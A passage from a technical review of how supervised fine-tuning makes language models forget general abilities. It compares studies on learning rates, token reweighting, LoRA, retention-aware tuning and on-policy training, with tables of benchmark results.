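| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | Code, further pretraining | 6.4 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 6.2 | 1.3 to 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Maths, further pretraining | 12.9 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
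| Nemotron code reasoning, 14B | Code | 14.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Nemotron code reasoning, 7B | Code | 17.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| OpenMath2, 8B | Maths | 28.8 | 4.2 | 24.6 |

OpenMath2 appears to have a very large loss, 24.6 points, but the comparison is less fair than the others. Harmon and colleagues list it among models that started from an instruction-tuned one, although its maximum possible forgetting is identical to that of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the pretrained model was apparently the baseline. Pretrained models had worked examples in their prompts and fine-tuned models did not, so some of the loss may reflect trouble with the answer format.

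LIMO, s1.1, OpenThinker2 and OpenThinker3 all have a negative tax here, meaning they gained more than they lost on multiple-choice questions. They are also four of the eight maths models that Tang and colleagues tested. Those eight lost an average of 19 points on IFEval and 40 points on labelling the answer in the right language. For these four to have lost nothing, the other four would have had to lose an average of 37 and 81 points. It is much more likely that the same models improved on one kind of test and got worse on another.

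### Does multiple-choice knowledge survive best?

This contrast suggests that knowledge measured by multiple choice survives fine-tuning better than the ability to follow instructions, keep to a format, use tools or write freely, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In Tang and colleagues' results, the seven measures of instructions, format and language fell by an average of 40 points, and the four measures of correct answers by an average of 21. In *CapTrack*, the losses in knowledge and skills came mainly from maths and coding problems, where the model has to write out a solution. Goedel-Prover, a model fine-tuned to write formal proofs, lost its ability to use tools.

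But the rule has many exceptions. After legal SFT, Gemma lost much more in knowledge and skills than in instruction following. Llama's loss in reasoning came largely from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. In *CapTrack*, tool use was mostly stable after SFT, apart from a 7.2% fall for Llama, mainly on multi-turn tasks. In Yuan's preference-training study, the finance model lost 30 points at sorting queries into five categories, a task close to multiple choice, but under 4 points at tool calls.

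Multiple choice also makes losses look smaller than they are, because a model that guesses evenly among $k$ options still gets some of the forgotten questions right. If it forgets the answers to a share $d$ of the questions, its score falls by only $d(1 - 1/k)$. A 20-point loss of knowledge therefore lowers the score by 15 points on a four-option test and 10 points on a yes-or-no test. The coding models' score on yes-or-no planning questions fell from 77.0% to 65.9%, the smallest drop in the table. If the models guessed evenly whenever they didn't know the answer, the share of questions they could answer without guessing fell from 54% to 32%. That 22-point loss is about the same as the loss in English reading comprehension.

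Scoring can also be more lenient. *CapTrack* falls back on a judge model when a multiple-choice answer is in the wrong format, so a model that stops formatting its answers correctly doesn't necessarily score lower on the knowledge test.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared pretrained code models with their instruction-tuned versions and found what they call an instruction-tuning tax. Instruction tuning comes before most supervised fine-tuning on a domain, but the training works the same way. In an infilling task, the model sees the code before and after a gap and must write only the missing part. In a completion task, it continues a program from a description in the comments.

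On SAFIM, a set of 17,720 infilling problems in four programming languages, instruction tuning lowered the score of the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder from 64.3% to 11.0% and that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder from 69.7% to 57.4%. On both completion tests, the tuned model beat its base model in all seven pairs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, rose from 35.9% to 58.3% on ClassEval, where it had to write the methods of a class. Infilling and completion both require the model to write code, so the difference between multiple-choice and free-form answers can't explain why the results differ so much.

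Chang and colleagues read samples of the failed answers to find out why. Unnecessary extra code accounted for 10% of the sampled SAFIM failures from the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before instruction tuning and 58% after. Instruction tuning teaches a model to give a full response to a request, which helps it write a whole method but ruins the answer when it only needs to fill a gap of a few lines.

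Their figures for another infilling test are less reliable. They highlight a relative loss of 61% for the smallest DeepSeek model, which would mean solving about 390 fewer of the test's 1,033 problems. But in their own problem-by-problem count, the instruction-tuned version gained 103 problems and lost only 48, so it solved 55 more than the base model. The DeepSeek models' SAFIM scores do match the counts for that test.

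The abilities most at risk therefore seem to be those that require behaviour unlike that in the training examples. A model fine-tuned only on English meal descriptions gives estimates in English, and one fine-tuned only on flashcards gives short answers. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in checkpoints saved during SFT on maths or code. Some behaviours got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while those that conflicted more directly with the training task kept getting worse. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on maths had lost 7.4 points on IFEval at the first checkpoint they tested and 11.8 by the end.

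On this view, fine-tuned models do well on multiple-choice tests partly because picking an answer rarely conflicts with a habit learned from the training data. When it does conflict, scores can fall, as they did for the coding models that wrapped their answers in programs.

### Narrow data and heavy training

The training of the nutrition models differed from the training in *CapTrack* in several ways, all of which would tend to increase forgetting. Tang and colleagues went through their 40,000 examples ten times, for a total of 400,000 counting repeats, compared with 60,000 for each model in *CapTrack*. Every example asked for the same kind of answer, and none of the data was general. The learning rate, which can greatly change the amount of forgetting by itself, was ten times as high. Comparing the two studies can't show how much each difference contributed.

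One experiment in *CapTrack* isolates the effect of subject matter. It replaced the legal dataset with an equally large sample from Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, and kept the other settings the same. With the general data, some abilities held up better and others worse, so legal content as such was not the main cause of the losses. But the legal dataset was already half general, and its legal half called for many kinds of answer, from summaries to case analysis. The nutrition data were narrow in both subject and kind of answer.

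Comparisons between public models suggest that training on more varied data reduces forgetting. OpenThinker3 and the smaller Nemotron code model both have 7 billion parameters and started from the same Qwen model. OpenThinker3, which was trained on data from several domains, forgot 8.4% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for the Nemotron model, which was trained only on coding data. Harmon and colleagues think the narrower data are the likely reason, but they did not control for the amount of data or the other training settings. They also found no single factor that explained all their results.

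The amount of training is also only a rough guide to how much a model forgets. Harmon and colleagues tested INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and found just 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. The model had also improved little at the maths it was meant to learn. The researchers suspect that the training barely changed the model, which would explain why it did little harm.

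Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder base model on up to 185,000 public examples of coding instructions, and its average score on three infilling tests fell by 2.1 points. Qwen's official instruction-tuned version, made from the same base model, scores 5.2 points below the base model on those tests. Qwen's developers probably trained it for longer and on more data, but they have not released the data, so it is hard to say what caused the extra loss.

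### Tasks that improved

Fine-tuning on one task often improves others. Elcock and colleagues measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including truthfulness, flattery, social bias and acceptance of correction, in four instruction-tuned models before and after supervised fine-tuning on maths or code. Averaging the results over the two training tasks gives 60 comparisons, of which 28 moved in the desirable direction, 30 moved in the undesirable one and two did not change. Changes ranged from a loss of 26.0 points to a gain of 18.4, with an average size of 5.0. The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is weaker refusal of harmful requests, but many other behaviours can also change.

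They also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, which classed 32 of the 60 behaviours as unchanged and 18 as shifted, and left 10 undecided. So although the gains and losses nearly cancelled, 30% of the behaviours had clearly changed.

The reasoning models that Harmon and colleagues tested made gains well outside competition maths. In a group of questions covering general facts, short stories and counting objects, LIMO forgot 2.0% and correctly answered 11.1% that it had previously got wrong. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 forgot 7.2% of the logic questions and gained 13.8%. Harmon and colleagues think such gains often come from making better use of what the model already knew. A habit of working through problems step by step, for example, would help with counting objects as much as with algebra.

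Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on one task and lower it on a closely related one. In the training run by Chang and colleagues, training on coding instructions raised the model's score on ClassEval completion from 35.9% to 59.3% but lowered its score on BigCodeBench, another completion test, from 39.7% to 27.9%.

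## Learning rate and the size of the change to the model

Developers often have little control over what their training data cover, but they can control how much training changes the model. The most important setting is the learning rate. The same model trained on the same data can lose one point on other tasks at one learning rate and thirty at another, often with little difference on the domain task.

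### Steps, batches and epochs

During SFT, the training program takes a batch of examples, averages the slopes of the loss over them and changes the weights once. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. With $N$ examples, batches of $B$ and $E$ epochs, the model takes $EN/B$ steps. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it, an optimiser that rescales the slopes so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. Over a whole run, a weight can therefore move by at most about

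$$\eta \times \frac{EN}{B}$$

For example, 10,100 examples in batches of 16 give 631 steps per epoch, or about 12,600 steps in 20 epochs. Over that many steps, a weight can move by at most about 0.013 at a learning rate of 1e-6 (one millionth), and by at most about 0.063 at 5e-6. In practice, weights move much less, because many steps partly cancel and most training schedules lower the rate towards the end.

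Adding epochs adds steps of the same size. Increasing the batch size means fewer steps, each based on a less noisy average. If a developer multiplies both the batch size and the learning rate by four, the limit on the total change to the model stays the same, but the model takes a quarter as many steps, each four times as long, which greatly affects forgetting.

### Similar domain gains at a lower rate

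In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen and Gemma models at learning rates from 1e-6 to 2e-5. One of their datasets, MedCalc, has 10,100 training examples. Each contains a short patient note, a question that requires a clinical calculation, such as a stroke-risk score, and a target answer that includes the reasoning. They trained for up to 20 epochs in batches of 16 and kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score. They tested general ability on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of Python problems), but left out any test on which the base model scored below 50%.

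| Model | MedCalc, 1e-6 | MedCalc, 5e-6 | General suite, 1e-6 | General suite, 5e-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

Raising the learning rate fivefold increased MedCalc scores by an average of 2.4 points but lowered scores on the general suite by 31 points. Gemma's MedCalc score did not improve.

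The lower rate did not remove the loss altogether. When Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of the fine-tuned Gemma model with those of its base model, the blend scored 76.4% on the general suite, 9 points more than the fine-tuned model. Unless the blend also outscored the base model, fine-tuning at 1e-6 had lowered Gemma's score by at least 9 points. The losses in *CapTrack* also came from training at this rate.

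In ESCI, the other main dataset, the task is to classify a product as an exact match for a shopper's query, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Lower learning rates again gave the better trade-off when the target answers included reasoning, but when the targets were only labels, 5e-6 did about as well as 1e-6.

A learning rate can also be too low. Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a coding model, on 395,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA. A rate of 5e-6 gave the best trade-off, and 5e-7 limited the maths score.

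They suggest that large learning rates may explain part of the severe forgetting reported in earlier papers, many of which used 5e-6 or 2e-5. This explanation is also plausible for Tang and colleagues' nutrition models, but nobody has repeated that experiment at a lower rate.

### Why longer steps do more damage

Lin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that training has to reduce the loss on the domain data by a fixed amount $\Delta_\star$. They show that the loss on general data then rises by at most

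$$\Delta L(P_1) \le k_1 \Delta_\star + k_2 \Delta_\star^2 \lambda$$

Here $P_1$ is the general data, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. The step size $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far one step moves the model's probabilities towards the training answers. At 0 the probabilities don't change, and at 1 they match the training data. A lower learning rate gives a smaller $\lambda$.

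The two terms are sums over many training steps. Each step does some damage proportional to $\lambda$ and some proportional to $\lambda^2$. If a developer halves $\lambda$, the model needs about twice as many steps to reach the same domain gain. The damage proportional to $\lambda$ halves per step, so its total stays the same, while the damage proportional to $\lambda^2$ falls to a quarter per step, so its total halves. Lowering the learning rate can therefore shrink the second term almost to nothing but does not change the first, which fits the losses that remained at 1e-6.

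The proof treats each training step as a blend of the model's current probabilities and the target ones, which only approximates SFT. It also assumes that the base model already predicts the general data well, that each step changes its predictions only slightly, that only a few tokens in the domain data need large changes, and that changes to those tokens spill over only a little to the rest. The last assumption is a strong one, because forgetting happens through this spillover. The result is an upper bound on the harm, so it gives a better guarantee for small steps but doesn't show that large steps must do more harm. It also applies to prediction loss, not to scores on tests such as IFEval.

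Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested the idea more directly. They trained four pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on conversations with an assistant at a range of learning rates, then compared checkpoints that had reached the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates scored lower on six general multiple-choice tests.

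They also measured how far the models' internal representations had moved. For a given layer, they found the $k$ main directions in which its activations vary, before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the average angle between the two sets:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos \sigma_i(Q_{base} Q_{FT}^{\top})$$

The rows of each $Q$ are the main directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. The angle is zero for identical models. At the same training loss, the angle was larger for models trained at higher learning rates.

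The reason seems to be that the angle grows roughly in proportion to the length of a step, while the loss improves less with each increase in length. Suppose a step of length $s$ adds $s$ to the angle and lowers the loss by $2s - s^2$. A step of length 1 then adds 1 to the angle and lowers the loss by 1. A step of length 0.2 adds 0.2 to the angle and lowers the loss by 0.36, which is about 0.56 of angle per unit of improvement. Training with shorter steps therefore takes more steps but adds less to the angle for the same improvement in the loss.

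The safe step size also depends on the base model. Rofin and colleagues studied sharpness, which is how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its weights. Sharpness rose as developers lowered the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which is standard practice. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, sharpness and later forgetting both jumped when its developers began to lower the rate. However, a direct test did not show that lowering the rate caused the rise in sharpness. When Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, sharpness followed much the same path whether or not they lowered the rate. They suspect that the run was too short or that the switch to different pretraining data disturbed it.

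Lower learning rates require more computing time, and below some point they stop helping. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained very small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower rates reduced forgetting, but each further reduction helped less. Once the rate was low enough, halving it again doubled the number of steps without improving the model.

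### Giving hard tokens less weight

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend mainly on hard tokens, which are tokens in the training answers that the base model gives a low probability. As in the contract-law example, training pushes hardest on these. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while one with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of only 0.05. Most tokens in MedCalc are easy, typically with a probability close to 1, and the hard ones tend to be medical facts, such as the 3 in a conversion factor for opioid doses.

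By the same theory, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hard tokens per example, so four times as many hard tokens would halve it. This may be why the ESCI models tolerated a higher learning rate when they learned only labels, which are short and contain few hard tokens.

Lin and colleagues therefore propose Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by a weight

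$$w = p^{1/\tau}$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for the token. This formula comes from a trade-off between favouring tokens with a low loss and spreading the weight widely, and $\tau$ sets the balance. With $\tau = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.04. No weight may fall below 0.01, so the model still learns hard tokens, only more slowly. As their probabilities rise, so do their weights.

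The method recalculates $\tau$ for each batch as the median of the examples' average losses. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, Qwen3 4B never got above 21.7% on MedCalc at a learning rate of 5e-6, compared with 58.3% when $\tau$ was recalculated. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor result to excessively small weights, but this can't be the whole explanation, because recalculating $\tau$ makes the weights even smaller whenever the median loss is below 1.

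The table shows average MedCalc and general scores for the three models. L2 regularisation penalises changes to the weights, Wise-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the base model's, and FLOW makes whole examples count less in training if they are hard for the base model.

| Method | MedCalc, 1e-6 | General, 1e-6 | MedCalc, 5e-6 | General, 5e-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
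| L2 regularisation | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Wise-FT | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At a learning rate of 5e-6, TALR preserves 12 points more general ability than ordinary SFT and scores 1.7 points lower on MedCalc, which is a very good trade-off. At 1e-6, it preserves only 2.4 points more and scores 3.3 points lower, which is harder to recommend. Ordinary SFT at 1e-6 keeps 19 points more general ability than TALR at 5e-6 and scores only 0.8 points lower on MedCalc, so a developer who can use the lower rate gains more from that than from TALR.

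Lin and colleagues also tried a small penalty for moving away from the base model's predictions. It made almost no difference at any of three learning rates.

### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA's very poor results in that table come from an unfair comparison, because Lin and colleagues trained it at the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, and LoRA needs much higher ones. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested many learning rates for each method on Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The company's *lora primer* lists keeping the full fine-tuning rate when switching to LoRA as a common mistake.

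If that tenfold ratio holds for MedCalc, training LoRA at 1e-6 and 5e-6 is like full fine-tuning at 1e-7 and 5e-7. Lin and colleagues found 5e-7 too low on the maths data. LoRA's MedCalc score was also still rising with the learning rate, from 18.1% to 26.6%. A fair test would have included rates up to at least 1e-5, and probably 5e-5.

One of the general scores also looks like an error. Gemma with LoRA scored exactly 12.41% on the general suite at both learning rates, although its MedCalc score rose from 22.3% to 38.6%. Full fine-tuning at 1e-6 changed the model's behaviour much more, yet its general score was 67.3%. A fault in loading or scoring the LoRA model seems more likely than forgetting. The two Qwen models averaged 66.2% on the general suite after LoRA at 5e-6, against 43.8% after ordinary SFT, but they learned far less about MedCalc with LoRA.

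In an older study, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) handled the learning rate better by searching for the best rate separately for each method. They trained Llama 2 7B on code or maths and measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of everyday inference and school science. After training on coding instructions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests and a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%, but the LoRA model had also learned less code. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval, at just under 50%, and still forgot less.

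After 16 epochs on maths instructions, by contrast, the general scores were nearly the same, at 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for LoRA of rank 256. At the same level of maths skill, full fine-tuning forgot slightly less. Biderman and colleagues conclude that higher ranks learn more and forget more.

Later results are mixed too:

- *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. At large learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning in a test on RoBERTa, a small language model.
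- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training BERT, another small model, on several language tasks in turn. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet the fully fine-tuned models ended with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because they had learned each task better to begin with.
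- Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when they fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on maths text. They used a rate of 1e-5 for both methods. That may well be too low for LoRA, which would explain why it learned less but not why it forgot more.

LoRA therefore often forgets less, partly because it often learns less. When models are compared at equal domain skill, its advantage is clearer for code than for maths. Forgetting can still be large with LoRA, as in Yuan's finance model, which became much worse at sorting queries. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) calls the remaining drops in general accuracy a critical issue and proposes adding a penalty during LoRA training to limit them.

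Claims that a new version of LoRA is better also need checking against the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants. The methods worked best at different learning rates, and when each used a suitable rate, their best scores were within 1% to 2% of each other. The study covers how well the methods learn, but not how much they forget. The best rate can also depend on the rank. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), it either stays about the same as the rank increases or falls in inverse proportion to the rank, depending on how the developer initialises and scales the added matrices.

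### Tuning for gain and retention together

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports the most thorough search over training settings. Joshi and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs on one of three tasks: chemistry questions, choosing and filling in calls to software tools, and questions from the US bar exam. For each task they tried all 21 combinations of seven learning rates, from 5e-6 to 1e-4, and three batch sizes, with three seeds per combination.

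They also revisited cases in which other researchers had reported severe forgetting, and changed only the learning rate and batch size. The table gives the results in percentage points. "Loss elsewhere" is the average drop on five or six other tests.

| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on new task | Loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 5e-5 | 64 | 26.1 | 10.7 |
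| Qwen2.5 7B, tool use | 1e-5 | 16 | 25.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 5e-5 | 128 | 9.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 1e-5 | 16 | 12.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 5e-5 | 128 | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 5e-6 | 32 | 18.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 1e-4 | 128 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 2e-5 | 16 | 6.2 | 2.7 |

After training on tool use, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the tool-use test with the gentler setting than with the harsher one, a difference of one question out of 97, but it lost 9.27 fewer points on other tasks. Most of the harsher setting's extra loss was in following instructions. The IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 40.1% with the harsher setting and to 69.9% with the gentler one. The MMLU score barely changed with either.

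These two runs also show that the total movement of the weights is a poor guide to how much a model loses. With 4,046 training examples, the gentler run took about 506 steps and the harsher one about 126. By the formula above, a weight could have moved at most about 0.005 in the gentler run and 0.006 in the harsher one, yet the harsher run lost over seven times as much. A few large steps seem to do more harm than many small ones, as Rofin and colleagues would predict.

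Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing the setting with the highest joint utility,

$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R$$

where $\Delta_L$ is the gain on the new task and $\Delta_R$ is the change in the average score on the general suite, which is negative when the model forgets. In other words, $U$ is the domain gain minus the alignment tax. Their suite for this purpose covers nine abilities, including coding, maths, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. An alternative rule sets a limit on the loss, such as 2 points, and takes the largest gain within it.

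The rule makes comparisons easy, but it gives the two terms equal weight, and a hospital that uses a model only for clinical calculations might reasonably weight them differently. In the MedCalc table, where the base scores are the same for every method, ordinary SFT at a learning rate of 1e-6 ranks first with a total of 122.6, just ahead of TALR at the same rate with 121.8. At 5e-6, TALR and Wise-FT are almost level at about 104.

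On the chemistry task, the joint rule selected a setting that gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4. Choosing by chemistry score alone would have increased the gain by 2.2 points and the loss by 7.1. On tool use, both rules selected the same setting, a learning rate of 2e-5 with a batch size of 16, which gained 28.5 points and lost 2.8. The harsher tool-use setting in the table did not have the highest tool-use score, so a developer who searched all 21 settings and chose by that score alone would also have avoided the large loss.

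The bar exam was much harder to learn without forgetting. The best joint setting gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 on other tasks, with maths falling from 72.3% to 52.9% and IFEval from 73.3% to 50.4%. Limiting the loss to 3 points cut the gain to 7.3. Self-distillation, which trains on the model's own answers, did better on this task. Choosing the learning rate carefully can therefore remove most of the loss on some tasks, but not all.

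Recommended learning rates differ widely between studies. Lin and colleagues favour 1e-6 for MedCalc, while Joshi and colleagues' best joint settings range from 2e-5 to 5e-5. The number of training steps explains much of this difference. Gemma reached its best MedCalc score at 1e-6 after about 12 epochs (roughly 7,600 steps), while the chemistry run had only 334 steps at 3e-5. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is about 0.008 for Gemma and 0.010 for the chemistry run. It therefore makes little sense to copy a learning rate from a paper without checking how long the model was trained.

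For a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches give more training steps. At the lower rates, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task, with no additional forgetting. A third epoch at a low rate brought only modest gains on chemistry, and the results were still worse than after two epochs at a higher rate.

High learning rates do the most harm on tests that need free-form answers. At the highest rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, while multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8. Lin and colleagues also found that a learning rate of 5e-6 did less harm on multiple-choice tests. Rofin and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests to measure general ability, so their results probably understate the damage.

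### Finding a good setting cheaply

Testing nine abilities for each of 21 settings takes a lot of computing, so Joshi and colleagues first tried using fewer tests. Of the 84 possible sets of three tests, 23 led to the same choice of setting as the full suite on the chemistry task, for both SFT and self-distillation. They picked one of the 23, made up of MMLU, the maths benchmark MATH, and WildGuardTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. On tool use and the bar exam, these three tests again led to the same choices as all nine. The other 22 sets did nearly as well, lowering joint utility by at most 1.4 points.

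This works for choosing a setting because most of the nine abilities rise and fall together across settings. The developer still needs a broader test suite to measure the remaining loss. Some abilities may not follow the others, as *CapTrack* found with multilingual robustness.

The other shortcut is to try fewer settings:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate, which is 3e-5 on their list of seven.
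2. If the general suite has fallen by more than 2 points, try the middle of the lower rates, 1e-5. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher ones, 5e-5. Continue in this way until no rates are left to try.
3. Take the setting with the highest joint utility so far and test it with the next larger batch size. If that is better, repeat the search at that batch size. If not, stop.

With seven learning rates, the search takes three runs and the batch-size check takes one more, so the method tests 4 settings instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the setting it chose scored 2.7 points below the best one in joint utility, because the 2-point rule steers the search away from high rates and the best setting had a loss of 9.9 points. Joshi and colleagues tested the search on the same results they had based it on, so it may do somewhat worse on new tasks.

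A warning sign during training would take even less work, because it would need no general tests. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and several measures of how far the weights moved from their starting values. None differed noticeably between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that did not. This is unsurprising for the training loss, since Rofin and colleagues found different amounts of forgetting at the same loss. The angle between internal representations might be a better signal than the distance between weights, because it reflects what the model computes. It correlated with forgetting in the models with 1 billion parameters, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict which runs will forget catastrophically.

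## Training on the model's own answers or on other people's

Even at its best joint setting, SFT on the bar exam lowered Qwen2.5 7B's scores on other tasks by almost 10 points. Several research groups think the deeper problem is who wrote the training answers. Ordinary SFT is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers written by people or another model. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just generated. These groups claim that off-policy training causes most of the forgetting and that on-policy training largely avoids it.

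This is plausible, because other people's answers contain more hard tokens than the model's own, and hard tokens cause the largest updates in SFT. But a model can't improve just by repeating its own answers, so on-policy training also needs a signal of which answers are good. In reinforcement learning (RL), that signal is a reward, such as a point for each correct answer.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

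Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and six general tests. With RL, the average score on the general tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, models that scored high on the new task did substantially worse on the general tests, especially after training on maths.

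They looked for a quantity that would predict the loss whatever the training method, and settled on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$:

$$E_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average is over prompts $x$ from the new task, and the sum is over possible answers $y$. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It is large if the fine-tuned model is very unlikely to give answers that the base model often gives. Calculating it doesn't require testing the model's older abilities.

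To study the relationship with less compute, the researchers trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

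RL tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose the base model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Rewarding correct answers tends to scale both up in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. SFT on demonstrations that all use B pushes the probability of B towards 1. Both resulting models would always be right, but the divergence from the base model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, for RL and log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-right model closest to the base model, under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't strictly meet. The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but that version predicted forgetting almost as well.

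On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT. This suggests that the benefit came from training on the model's own answers, not from learning from wrong ones. In the digit experiment, the researchers used SFT with the correct labels that were closest to the base network's own predictions. This network forgot even less than the one trained with RL.

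The digit result weakens the simple form of the claim. SFT can retain old abilities very well if its target answers are close to what the model would have generated. A lower learning rate may also keep the model close to its starting point, so the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not by itself show that on-policy data are necessary.

### Old answers and fresh ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The answers used for SFT came from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Across the three tasks, the two largest models lost an average of 25 points on other tests after SFT and 0.5 points after GRPO. On Countdown, they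 also improved far more with GRPO.

Chen and colleagues then tried SFT on correct answers that each model had written itself before training began, but this did not prevent forgetting. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points with its own answers, 28.9 with the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting and still reached about the same score on the new task. This is some of the best evidence for the on-policy claim, because the two kinds of SFT use the same training loss and differ only in when the model wrote the answers.

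KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here. Its correlation with the number of points lost was 0.52, so it explained only about 27% of the variation, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues pooled different tasks. Llama 3.2 1B lost 24 points when it learned Countdown from the larger model's answers, with a divergence of 1,255. It lost 35 points when it learned MMLU from its own old answers, though the divergence was only 39. KL divergence may therefore be useful for comparing training runs on the same task but not on different tasks.

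The learning rate is a serious complication. The smaller models were trained at 1e-4, which is high for full fine-tuning. Adam also rescales the gradients, so a model can still make large updates when training on answers it already assigns high probability. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on the model's own old answers at the lower rate of 1e-5. The model forgot less but did not reach the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs.

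Their simulation has a similar weakness. It represents old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. In the simulation, the SFT objective damages the old curve, while the RL objective leaves it largely intact. But SFT used a learning rate 15 times as high as RL's. It failed to learn the new curve at RL's rate, and they report no rates in between.

### Maths training by SFT and by RL

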